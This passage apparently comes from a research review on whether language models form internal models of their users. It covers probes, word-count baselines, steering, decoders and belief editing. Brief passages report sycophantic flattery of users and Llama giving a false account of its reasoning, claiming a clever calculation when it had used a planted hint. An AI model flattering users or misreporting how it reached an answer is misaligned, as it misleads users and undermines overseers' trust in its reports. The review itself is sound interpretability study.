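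Var(T) is how much T varies from case to case, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much variation remains on average once one knows O. The ceiling is the same quantity with I in place of O. The headroom is the gap between them, and it is the range in which a probe can show that a model has worked out something beyond the simple description. For attributes that come in groups, Garg uses accuracy instead of the share of variation. The probe's score then becomes

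U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 1 when the probe recovers everything the conversation could reveal beyond the word counts, and 0 when it does no better than the word counter.

In principle, a conversation's word counts hold nearly the same information as its text, as Garg points out, but a classifier with only a few thousand labelled examples can learn less from the counts. A word counter can connect "hook turn" with Melbourne only if its training examples include people from Melbourne who mention hook turns. A language model has already learned the connection in pre-training, so the headroom measures what the model contributes from its own knowledge and computation.

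Probes sometimes score well on this scale. Other researchers had trained probes to read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama 2's activations, and these explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation. The spelling of the names alone explained 61 percent, and the probes recovered 70 to 77 percent of the rest. For places within New York City, the spelling explained 33 percent and the best probe 36, so hardly any of that probe's success could be credited to the model.

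Gender is the user attribute with the most headroom. Nobody can calculate its true ceiling, because that would require knowing how well an ideal reader could do on these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. With the rounded figures,

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

and with unrounded figures it is 0.27. Read literally, the probe recovered about a quarter of what the word counter missed.

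That reading would be a mistake, because dividing by 0.08 magnifies small errors. The uncertainty in the floor, from 0.89 to 0.94, allows any U between 0 and 0.45. If some of the role-played users gave no clue to their gender and the true ceiling were 0.95, U would be 0.67. The two-point difference between the probe and the counter amounts to roughly 12 to 18 conversations in a test set of this size. On age the headroom is only 0.02, so one point of accuracy changes U by 0.5, compared with 0.02 if the floor were 0.50. The negative U for education is no more meaningful than the positive U for gender. Garg therefore sets U aside for these four attributes and compares the raw scores.

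### What matching the word counter does and does not prove

Probes read user attributes from LLaMa2Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A word counter, which has no user model, is equally accurate, so these accuracies don't show that LLaMa2Chat builds a model of its user.

LLaMa2Chat may still have a user model. The probes would have scored the same whether the network summarized "grandchildren" and "my pension" as "older adult" and adjusted its explanations accordingly, or merely carried the words forward, as any network must to answer a message. Garg says that the result leaves both possibilities open, and that deciding between them would take data in which the wording does not cue the attribute.

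Probes have other weaknesses that a comparison with word counts does not remove. A flexible enough probe can learn the task from the labels by itself, in which case its accuracy is not evidence about the network. Probes can also be surprisingly accurate on networks with random, untrained weights. And a network may carry information that it never uses. Having many activations is also a problem when examples are scarce. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) had 2,048 activations for each of 784 questions, enough for a simple classifier to fit the training examples by coincidence, so its probes used only the 16 directions along which the activations varied most. The study counts as evidence only the number of points by which a probe beats the best classifier working from text alone.

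Probes for sycophancy have the same problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect replies that tell people what they want to hear, and measured them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen honest one. A classifier based on word counts came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes on replies from Google's Gemma 3 12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 on replies from Llama 3.1 8B. A gap of 0.08 may be real, but it is only a small part of the probes' apparent success.

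### Separating the attribute from the wording

One remedy is to test a probe on data where the cues it could have learned in training no longer help. Another probe Garg re-examined was trained to tell true statements from false ones on sentences that compare numbers, then tested on translations from Spanish. A word counter trained on the number sentences was at chance on the translations (0.49), while the probe scored 0.97. The probe's U is 0.94, which is stable because the headroom is so large. Chen's released conversations would allow a milder version of this test. A probe trained on GPT-3.5's characters and tested on Llama's would have to beat a floor of 0.76 on gender, which leaves 24 points of headroom instead of 8.

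*Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether activations show which abilities a request calls for, and included a harder set of 220 requests with misleading surface wording. Probes identified all three target properties correctly on 60 percent of these requests, while text-only classifiers did so on 36 to 39 percent.

Misleading wording complicates the scoring of probes for user attributes in a way that it doesn't for requests. If a chatbot infers that a man asking about clothing design is a woman, its user model is wrong, but a probe that reads that model correctly would be marked wrong when scored against his actual gender. In role-played conversations, the stereotype and the label nearly always agree, so the probes' accuracies could not separate what the user was from what a model would assume.

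Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) make this criticism of Chen's data in *Reading Between the Prompts*, and designed their own data to avoid it. They trained probes only on opening messages, in which the user either stated an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or stated none, and the probes could answer "no information". They then ran the probes on templated conversations in which the user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing by friends. Some conversations contained neutral items such as bread, and others contained items that published research links to one group, such as beer for men. When the user had stated no attribute, all three open models they tested, from the Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, shifted towards the stereotyped group, most clearly for gender and race. For a number of groups, the stereotype outweighed even what the user had said at the start.

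A word counter trained on those opening messages could not have linked beer to men, because beer never appeared in them. The link must have come from the language model, so this experiment is much better evidence than the 2024 accuracies that something in the network connects what a user mentions with a kind of person. But the researchers took their readings with Chen's unfinished sentence, so they measured the model's state when it was about to give the user's gender. A model could associate beer with men at that moment without having inferred anything about the user's gender before then.

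Another way to keep the rest of the wording the same is to make small edits to a single message. *What gives you away*, a 2026 blog post, compared 520 pairs of messages that differed in one respect and recorded when a probe's answer about the user changed. In messages about price, adding a luxury word such as "five-star" changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, usually upwards, while adding a budget word such as "cheapest" changed it in 1 of 16. The overall pattern was much the same in a small Llama model and three larger open models. Results like these show what the probes respond to, but not whether the response is a conclusion about the user, since someone looking for a five-star hotel may be booking it for their boss.

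### Real people

Viégas and Wattenberg presented the dashboard at a 2025 workshop at Harvard, where some participants objected that certain probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. Proposals from the meeting included testing on real conversations as well as synthetic ones.

The most impressive result of that kind comes from the 2025 follow-up, in which Chen and colleagues ran probes trained only on role-played conversations on Reddit comments by people who had stated their own gender. The probes were right 89.5 percent of the time. They could not have learned the habits of real Reddit users in training, so this is stronger evidence than the same figure on synthetic data would be. But a mention of "my husband" is a strong clue to the writer's gender, and a word counter trained on the same role-played conversations might find it too, so the probes should be compared with that counter's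 score on the same comments. Reddit comments are also not requests to a chatbot, where the probes' accuracy may differ.

On real chats, the scores are much lower. In the 2026 study of conversation topics by Neplenbroek and colleagues, the best probes had a macro F1 of around 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the groups for an attribute, and around 70 when choosing between two equally common groups. Macro F1 counts every group equally, whatever its size. The researchers did not compare these probes with a word counter, so even the score of 70 may partly or wholly reflect vocabulary.

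The headroom can therefore disappear in two ways. Role-played users reveal so much that a word count scores about as well as any method could. Real users, asking about holidays or immigration policy, may reveal so little that no method could do much better than a word count, and then a low score is not evidence against the model either. A useful set of conversations would involve real people whose attributes an attentive reader could work out but a word counter could not. Nobody has yet published a comparison of probes and word counts on such conversations.

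### Whether the steering result survives

Garg's criticism does not apply to the steering experiments, because they do not depend on the probes' accuracy. The conversation is identical with and without steering, so its wording cannot explain why the steered reply recommends a more expensive apartment. Garg presents the floor as a complement to interventions, because it limits what a probe's score can prove before anyone has intervened but does not show whether a network uses the information. Chen's control probes all scored below the word counter, yet they steered better than the reading probes.

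It is less clear what the steering direction represents. A probe trained on role-played rich and poor users finds whatever separates the two sets of conversations, which may be the user's wealth or just talk of expensive things. Adding a "luxury" direction to the activations would also raise the price of the apartments, and subtracting it could produce the reply about flights to Hawaii, if that makes cheap options more prominent and drives out the rest. The best evidence that the direction represents the user's wealth is that steering had the same effects as telling the model about the user. This evidence is not conclusive, because a user who says they are rich also brings up the idea of luxury.

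An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking the steered model for something that concerns somebody else, such as a birthday present for a friend who is short of money or a weekly budget for a character in a story. If the direction represents the user's wealth, recommendations for the user should become more expensive while the friend's present and the character's budget stay about the same. If everything becomes more expensive, the direction represents luxury in general.

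Steering shows that moving the activations along this direction is enough to change the reply, but the researchers choose how far to move them. An ordinary mention of a pension might move the activations a tenth as far, or not at all. The 2025 follow-up addresses this with a causal mediation analysis, which measures the two steps from user to reply separately. Chen and colleagues first measured how the user's attributes change the activations, using probes and also removing single words from the message to see how the probes' readings changed. They then altered the activations and measured how the reply changed. They conclude that the user model plays a causal role in all the models they tested.

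For the reasons already given, the second step is sound evidence, but the first relies on probes reading role-played text, where word counts predict user attributes best. Joining the two steps also assumes that conversation shifts the activations about as much as the researchers did. The most direct check would start with replies that already differ, such as the advice a chatbot gives to users who come across as rich and poor, and remove the direction from the activations in both cases. If the replies then became alike, the direction would be responsible for the difference. If they still differed, the cause would be something else in the conversation, and the topic would be an obvious candidate. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández come nearest to this in their 2025 experiments. They steered models that had drifted towards a stereotype back towards the group the user had stated, and report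 that this countered the stereotype's effect.

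## Defining a model's belief about the user by its behaviour, and editing it

Most of the probe studies scored a reading as correct when it matched the user's real or assigned attribute, so a probe that correctly detected a chatbot's mistaken belief about the user would have been scored as wrong. Because a model's replies depend on what it takes the user to be, the standard for scoring a probe has to come from the model's own behaviour.

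### Revealed belief

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, defines a model's beliefs about a user by its answers to follow-up questions. Suppose a user mentions the Shibuya Crossing and then asks, "Where can I renew my driver's license?" If the model recommends a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan, although the user may only have been there on holiday. The study calls this a revealed belief. "Belief" here means a pattern in the model's answers, and the pattern should hold over several questions. For example, a model that takes someone for French should quote exchange rates in euros and also name Paris when asked about the capital.

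To measure a revealed belief, the researchers add a follow-up question to a conversation and collect several replies. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each reply and chooses which value of the attribute it assumes, with "none of the above" among the options. It does this m times with the options in different orders. The probability of a value a is then

p(a) = average over replies of (1/m) Σ_j p_judge(a | reply, order j)

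and the revealed belief is the value with the highest p(a).

The weak point is the choice of follow-up question, because a question can introduce its own assumption. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to "write a story about me", the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations, they found only two requests that were not heavily biased, which asked for a Wikipedia-style fact box about the user and the user's obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only on the smaller of their two models, Llama 3.1 8B. They kept a conversation only if both requests revealed the same gender. A revealed belief therefore depends on which questions are asked, and where reasonable questions give different answers, the model may have no single belief.

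### Training a decoder

Follow-up questions show what a model assumes about the user, but not where the assumption is in its activations. Choi and colleagues trained a second network, a decoder, to read such assumptions from the activations. They first built SynthSys, a large set of examples covering 80 user attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example pairs a system prompt (text that a chatbot receives before the conversation starts) with a user message whose answer depends on the attribute. In one example, the system prompt describes a user who exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

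They then kept only the pairs in which the model's revealed belief matched the intended value. The value also had to be more probable than it was when the model saw the same message without the system prompt. For instance, Llama tends to assume that users are American, so advice suited to an American doesn't show that the model used the system prompt. About 79,000 of 399,000 examples passed for Llama 3.1 8B, and about 110,000 of 422,000 for the 70B version.

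The decoder starts as a copy of the model it is trained to interpret. The researchers insert the model's activations into the decoder in place of a row of question marks, then add a question in plain English, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the decoder answers with the revealed belief. The activations come only from the user's message, so the decoder cannot read the sentence in the system prompt directly. They still contain some information about that sentence, because the model has already processed it.

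### Reading a belief and controlling it

The first test measured consistency, meaning how often the decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief. The hardest case was PRISM, the collection of real conversations in which Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 could infer little about users. On Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' actual genders, which supports the argument for a different answer key from the one used to train the probe. The 73 percent is harder to judge on its own, because always giving one answer would also score well if Llama's fact boxes and obituaries mostly assumed the same gender. The comparison with the probe does not rule this out, since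 a probe trained on actual genders could not learn which gender Llama tends to assume.

On the 70B model, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 47 percent of the time, no better than always choosing the larger group, which scored about 50 percent in the 2026 study of topics. Asking the model directly gave the correct answer 26 percent of the time with an open question and 6 percent with multiple choice. Given such low scores, the model was presumably declining to guess. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve.

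The second test was whether changing the decoder's answer also changed the model's replies. To change the answer from "female" to "male", the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each making "male" more probable. They put the adjusted activations back into the original model and checked whether its replies now assumed the user was a man. When the decoder read every layer of the network, the replies changed as intended for most pairs of values. A decoder that read a single middle layer reported the new value, but the replies changed much less, even though it had read beliefs about as well. A third version, which read different internal quantities at every layer, also read beliefs well, but editing with it failed to steer the replies. These failures are possibly because the adjustment finds any change that alters the decoder's answer, including changes that don't affect the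 rest of the model.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether editing neurons that affect Llama's behaviour would change the decoder's reading. They traced small groups of neurons that strongly affected which country Llama wrote in a user's fact box: 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then turned up the France neurons while the model processed a message from, for example, someone who ate kimchi stew every morning. Both the country in the fact box and the decoder's reading moved towards France, although the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind. This is stronger evidence than the first control test because the researchers chose the edit without using the decoder.

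### How much of the inference is the decoder's own

A decoder is itself a language model, so it could detect "kimchi" in the activations and infer the nationality itself. Because it is a copy of the model under study, it would probably also make the same mistakes, so its answer would match the revealed belief even if the model had inferred nothing. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the decoder much less information. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 active "concepts" from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. The researchers trained both parts to predict the continuation of web text, then trained the decoder further on SynthSys with gender and age left out. On gender and age, it did about as well as a decoder that reads the full activations.

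The bottleneck also lets people check what the decoder relied on. In one example, the system prompt said that the user was a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words such as "she", "her" and "girl". In a similar example with a man, they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Concepts like these leave the decoder little to work out, so the gender was already in the activations. But the system prompt had stated the gender, so these concepts could be active without the model inferring anything about the user.

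A simpler method is to ask the model what it assumes. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe their "mental model" of the person who wrote a message. When the message asked for personal advice, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". People rated the accuracy of GPT-4o's assumptions 4.3 out of 5 on average. This method works on closed models, whose internal states a decoder cannot access, but the assumptions a model states may not have influenced its reply, even if they are plausible.

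Cheng and colleagues checked for such an influence by training probes on the stated assumptions and steering replies along the directions the probes found. Most directions changed the amount of flattery as the researchers had predicted, but the direction for "the user is seeking objectivity" had the opposite effect. A model's label for an assumption therefore does not always describe what the associated activations do. Huang and colleagues found a plainer mismatch when they slipped the answer to a hard question about prime numbers into a user's message and then asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut. Llama tended to describe a clever calculation, while the decoder's output often mentioned the hint.

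### Belief Self-Distillation

Choi and colleagues read a belief with one tool and then tested whether the same tool could change it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained a single representation both to read beliefs and to change them. They chose 13 user attributes, including gender, income, political orientation, mood and trust in AI. For each real or invented conversation c, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, with the options in several orders. They averaged the model's probabilities into a distribution b_a(c) for each attribute a, and trained the representation to reproduce these distributions as the model's beliefs.

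The training uses two identical copies of the model, both with fixed weights. The teacher copy processes the conversation. At the last token, the researchers take its activations at one layer, h_T, and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128:

v = A h_T

The student copy never receives the conversation. It receives only a question about the user, such as which income level is most likely, and the researchers add the 128 numbers to its activations through a second matrix:

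h_S′ = h_S + B v

The student then answers the question. Everything it can know about this user has to come through v, the user vector. Training changes only A and B, to minimize the average over conversations and attributes of

KL = Σ_i b_i log(b_i / b̂_i)

where b_i is the probability the model gave to option i after processing the conversation and b̂_i is the student's. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree. If the model gives 80 percent to "university" and 20 percent to "school" while the student gives 50 percent to each, it is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4) ≈ 0.28 bits.

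People can read and edit the resulting vector. To change the model's belief about a user from male to female, for example, Holmov and colleagues subtract the average vector for conversations in which the model answered "male" from the average for "female", then add the difference to the model's activations through B. They tried 86 such changes on each of three open models and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers switched. For comparison, they steered the same activations with an ordinary difference of averages, without A and B, and with random vectors of the same size.

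| Model | Edit through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The gap on Llama is large, but this measure favours the trained method. The researchers trained B to change the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user and then scored the edits on the same kinds of question, whereas ordinary steering had no such training. Replacing B with a random matrix made the edits less effective in 85 of 86 cases on Llama, which confirms that B writes to a place that influences answers to the kinds of question used in training. Examples of ordinary replies are more relevant, but there are few. An edit changed the main character of a story in one case and the choice of film in another.

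Edits also affected attributes they were not meant to change. On Llama, 37 percent of answers about the 12 other attributes switched. Some of this would be sensible, since a system that revises its estimate of someone's income should also revise its estimate of their education. But the user vector may not separate the attributes. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of its mistakes, style of interaction and good or bad intent had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical. A model that had a single impression of whether someone was friendly would produce this pattern, and so would one that answered all four questions from the tone of the message.

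The effects go beyond survey answers. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on its beliefs about the user's traits or intentions, as did Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) in *Who's asking?*.

### Stated cues and natural conversations

Holmov and colleagues also tested how well probes trained the older way, on stated attributes, work in natural conversations. They put a statement such as "Hi! I don't have much money" before an ordinary request, such as a question about income tax, and trained probes to read the stated attribute from the activations. On new examples of the same kind, the probes for Llama had a macro F1 of 0.99. This fell to 0.43, with chance at about 0.34, when the probes were used to read what Llama assumed about users in natural conversations, where users hadn't stated the attribute. The other two models showed the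 same drop. Probes trained on the model's beliefs in natural conversations scored 0.70 on those conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues.

This weakens the 2025 results by Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, who trained their probes on opening messages with stated attributes. Those probes may largely detect that the user has just declared something. The drop does not mean that the results were wrong, because the 2025 probes could output "no information" and the researchers read them at a different point in the text. The beliefs in natural conversations may also often be weak guesses near the model's default, which a probe trained on firm declarations is unlikely to recognise.

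The default seems to account for much of the user vector. In all three models, the vectors for different conversations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 to their mean. The square of 0.9 is about 0.8, so only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length is specific to the user. Holmov and colleagues decoded the mean as a "default user": male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Only the last came with high confidence. In the mixture formula for predicting text, this default would be p(w), the model's assumption about the writer before it has any evidence.

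A model's starting assumptions about the user should not depend on how one asks about them, but they apparently do. Holmov and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B assumes by default that the user is a man, while in experiments by Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 models asked for a story "about me" almost always included a woman. Holmov and colleagues also found that the default continent was Europe, while Choi and colleagues found that the default country was the United States. Different conversations and questions probably explain the disagreement, in which case the "male" and "European" defaults partly reflect the method.

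The three models' user vectors are arranged in surprisingly similar ways. Holmov and colleagues compared the arrangements using CKA, a measure that is near 1 when two models place the same conversations in similar positions relative to one another and near 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. The average was 0.75. They also fitted a rotation that maps one model's user vectors onto another's, and tested it on conversations where the two models' beliefs about the user differed. After the rotation, probes for the second model identified the first model's belief 53 to 54 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent after a random rotation.

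Some agreement between the models was likely because they learned from overlapping web text and the researchers trained each user vector on the same conversations and the same 13 questions. Any two models that represent what a conversation is about should place similar conversations close together, whether or not they represent the people in them. The rotation result is also based on probe readings from the second model, not on its replies.

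### Removing what a cue adds

All the edits so far push a model towards a chosen belief. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, instead started with existing differences in film recommendations and removed their suspected cause. They generated pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user's messages hinted at a group without naming it, for example by mentioning a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games, or using the slang phrase "no cap". Each conversation ended with the same request for five films.

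Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models tested, while hints associated with white users changed none. For each pair of conversations, the researchers subtracted the model's activations in the neutral conversation from those in the conversation with hints, both taken at the end of the final request. The size of this difference correlated with how much the recommendations changed, at up to 0.87 where they changed a lot and much more weakly where they changed little. But almost any change in subject would produce a similar correlation, because talking about submarines, for example, would also shift both the activations and the list of films.

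The removal experiment is more informative. The researchers averaged the differences for one kind of hint into a direction v̂ of length 1 and subtracted it from the activations h during the reply:

h′ = h − α (v̂ · h) v̂

At α = 1, this removes the activations' component along v̂. In conversations that hinted at both race and age, the edit with α = 5 lowered the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race by about 13 percentage points in Qwen3 8B. Subtracting a random direction changed almost nothing. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points. The edit usually had a larger effect on the models' overall recommendations than an instruction to ignore demographics, which in Mistral 7B sometimes moved the recommendations closer to the stereotype.

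However, setting α = 5 does more than remove the part of h along v̂. It multiplies that part by 1 − α = −4, which reverses it and makes it four times as large. The effect grew with α, so the largest reductions come from pushing the model away from the hinted group rather than from removing the hint. The intervention was also only sometimes selective. In 18 combinations of model and hint, the researchers put two kinds of hint in one conversation and tried to remove the effect of one without changing the other. The targeted content fell significantly in seven combinations, and the other kind stayed unchanged in three of those.

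Yan and colleagues say they have traced a chain from cue to activation to behaviour, but they do not claim that the model first infers who the user is. "Kwanzaa" is a topic as well as a hint about a person, so a model that recommends films about Black families after a conversation about Kwanzaa may only be staying on the subject.

### From an editable state to a user model

A user model in the full sense must be a state that ordinary conversations produce and that is about the person, and a successful edit does not show that the edited state meets either condition.

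Belief Self-Distillation partly achieves the first of these. The user vector comes from the end of a real conversation, before anyone asks a question about the user, so the information needed to answer was already there. But the vector could hold either the conclusion "student" or only evidence for it, such as homework and an exam on Thursday, from which the student copy infers the answer when asked. The 128-number bottleneck is too wide to rule out the second possibility, because the 13 attributes have only 44 possible values between them, which leaves plenty of room for topics.

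The model's answers also depend on how a question is asked. Holmov and colleagues asked each question in several versions, with different wording or option order, and report that on average only 72 to 78 percent of the versions produced the model's most common answer for a conversation. Averaging over versions gives a steadier number, but it does not show that the model had a belief about, say, the user's politics before the researchers asked it to choose from five options.

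A stable inference about a person should also have similar effects however the model arrives at it. If a model first concluded "this is a woman" and then adapted its reply to that conclusion, a name, a hobby and a manner of speaking that all suggest a woman should change its replies in the same way. But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that replies to different groups suggested by the same kind of cue were more alike than replies to one group suggested by different kinds of cue. The paper interprets apparent race or gender effects as responses to specific signals, such as names or dialect. This result is hard to reconcile with a single internal summary of the user that alone controls the replies, though such a summary could still exist and affect them less than the cues do directly.

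A model also doesn't necessarily act on a belief that can be read from its hidden states. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that beliefs stayed readable in a model's upper layers, where editing them no longer changed its recommendations, and that an edit at a single token and layer had no effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), editing an agent's written reasoning in a simple grid world redirected its choices much more strongly than editing a hidden state that predicted how decisively it would act. Both results concern beliefs about tasks, but they suggest that a readable representation of a belief about the user may not be what causes a reply.

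Finally, almost all of the editing took place in small models. Holmov and colleagues edited only models of 7 or 8 billion weights, as did Yan and colleagues in their removal experiment, and Choi and colleagues ran their steering tests on the 8B Llama. The nearest evidence from a leading model comes from a bug in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines this bug using one copy of the model trained to describe its activations in words and another trained to reconstruct the activations from the description. Long before the model replied in Russian, the descriptions referred to a user whose first language was really Russian. In one conversation, the references began before the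 user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

The cause was faulty training examples in which the user's message had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. The model had apparently learned to look for signs that the writer of an English message spoke another language. This is a revealed belief in the sense of Choi and colleagues, since the model acted on a wrong assumption about its user without anyone steering it. But the descriptions often contain false details, and the same training examples would also teach a simpler rule, "when English sounds translated, reply in Russian", which needs no belief about a person.

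## Whether the model updates its picture of the user and forecasts the next turn

Most of the experiments so far measured a model's picture of its user only once. But each new message is evidence about the person, so a picture that guides the replies should change during the conversation. It might also include an expectation of what the person will do next.

### Changing the user halfway through

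A chatbot updates its picture of the user when the activations at later tokens reflect later evidence. It has no file on the user to revise, and the network computes the activations for each token once and never changes them. When a new message arrives, the network computes activations for the new tokens, which can draw on the earlier ones through attention, the mechanism that lets the computation at one token use information from others.

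An informal experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, tested how quickly a model updates its picture of the user. The experimenter trained probes to distinguish children, adolescents, adults and older adults, using the role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues. A language model then wrote conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In some, the user announced the change, for example when a child had to go to bed and his mother took over the computer. In others, the user changed without warning, for example from a child asking for a story about a flying brontosaurus to somebody who needed a memo about project deadlines. The probe's reading switched immediately after an announcement, and within two exchanges on average without one.

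These results are weak evidence that the model revised its view of the user. A memo about deadlines uses adult vocabulary, and in the conversations that trained the probes, word counts predict age as well as the probes do. One reader of the experiment similarly worried that the probes might be responding to the topic, or to the unfinished sentence about the user's age that the experimenter had added to get a reading. The scoring was also generous, since it ignored any return to the old group after the probe first identified the new one. The probe identified every switch to an adolescent immediately, but in one child-to-adult conversation it still classified the user as an adolescent after the adult's second message. It may default to "adolescent" when the evidence is mixed.

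Llama 3.2 3B's own answers disagreed with the probe. When the experimenter asked it directly for the user's age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the group. Either the model cannot report what its activations hold, or the probe detected clues to age that the model had never used to infer it. Steering the model towards the right group made its answers more accurate, but that would happen under either explanation.

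### Tracking what the user believes

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) examines something narrower than age, the user's belief about a particular fact. Kamdar collected 121 facts that people often get wrong, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who accepted a claim, rejected it or were unsure, and who implied their view in their first message. The conversation then moved to other subjects for three to six turns before returning to the claim with a neutral question. Kamdar applied two probes to Qwen3 8B's activations at the last token of that question, one for the user's belief and one for whether the claim was true.

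On facts that had not appeared in its training, the probe identified the user's belief 81.7 percent of the time, and a word counter did so 57.9 percent of the time. With the ceiling set to 1, Garg's scale gives

U = (0.817 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.57

This is better evidence than the 0.27 for gender in Chen's data, because the headroom is 42 points instead of 8. Part of the gap probably comes from the detour, whose unrelated words make word counting harder. When Kamdar took the reading right after the first message, the word counter scored 86.4 percent and the probe 93.1.

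Kamdar then blocked attention from the last token to the user's first message and retrained the probes under the same restriction. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing among three answers, even though the last token could still draw on the rest of the conversation, including the assistant's reply to that first message. Accuracy on whether the claim was true stayed above 80 percent. The model seems to have retrieved the belief from the transcript when the subject returned, rather than storing it as a lasting fact about the user. Kamdar notes that the test blocks a large class of pathways but does not prove that no lasting state exists.

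A model can track a user well by looking things up in the transcript, which is always available. But "the model's picture of the user" is then a less apt phrase, because the experiment found something closer to rereading notes than to having an opinion of someone.

Kamdar also looked for a single direction in the activations that would represent "the user believes this" for any fact. For each fact, Kamdar subtracted the average activations for users who rejected the claim from those for users who accepted it, then compared the resulting directions across facts. Their cosine similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2. Steering along the probe's direction did not reliably change the tone or length of the replies. Kamdar concludes that a model of this size has no easily accessible "user belief" direction.

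That is slightly too strong, because the probe worked on facts it had never seen and so must have relied on something the facts share. Suppose each fact's direction is a shared part s plus a part e that is peculiar to the fact, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated to one another and to s. The similarity between two facts is then

|s|² / (|s|² + |e|²) ≈ 0.15

so about 15 percent of each direction's squared length would be common to all of them. A probe trained on dozens of facts could find that much, while a push along it might do little. The true share may be higher, since each direction rests on only eight conversations and noise lowers the similarity. Tone and length are also odd things to measure. One would rather know whether the steered model started correcting a misconception that the user did not have.

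### When a direction changes its meaning

Following a user model through a conversation requires a probe whose readings mean the same thing at the start and at the end. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that this can fail. They studied directions for truth and ethics, not for traits of the user. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, they trained a classifier to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, including in conversations where the user had told the model to answer everything in reverse, so that the classifier could not simply learn which answer the model was about to give. With φ as the classifier's score, they then computed

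margin = Σ_q [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

The margin is positive if the classifier still separates true from false as it did at the start, and negative if the two are reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues replayed scripted conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed positive, but the margin for questions about chakras turned negative, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8 percent to zero. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. They interpret this as a sign that the model was playing a role, not that it had changed its mind. They also found that steering along the same direction could have opposite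 effects at different points in a conversation.

A probe for the user's age or wealth could drift in the same way. If a probe for expertise goes from reading "expert" to "beginner" over twenty turns, the model may have revised its estimate, or the direction the probe reads may no longer represent expertise. Retraining the probe for the situation under study, as Kamdar does, guards against this, but few of the user-model experiments followed a conversation long enough to need it.

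### A user is not a character in a story

Lampinen and colleagues saw much smaller changes when the model had merely written a science fiction story on a similar theme. This contrast matters because most research on how language models track beliefs uses stories. In the standard kind, Sally thinks the ball is in the basket, although somebody moved it while she was away. The model has to say what Sally believes, which has a definite answer because the narrator has described what she saw, and Sally, unlike a user, will not read the model's reply.

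A user reveals their beliefs indirectly, and the assistant's replies may change those beliefs within a minute. The assistant can ask the user what they believe, but it has to consider the user's beliefs unprompted while working on a task. Doing this unprompted may be the hard part even in stories. Shekkizhar and colleagues cite a test called SimpleToM, in which leading models of 2024 identified a character's state of mind more than 95 percent of the time but predicted the character's behaviour less than half the time.

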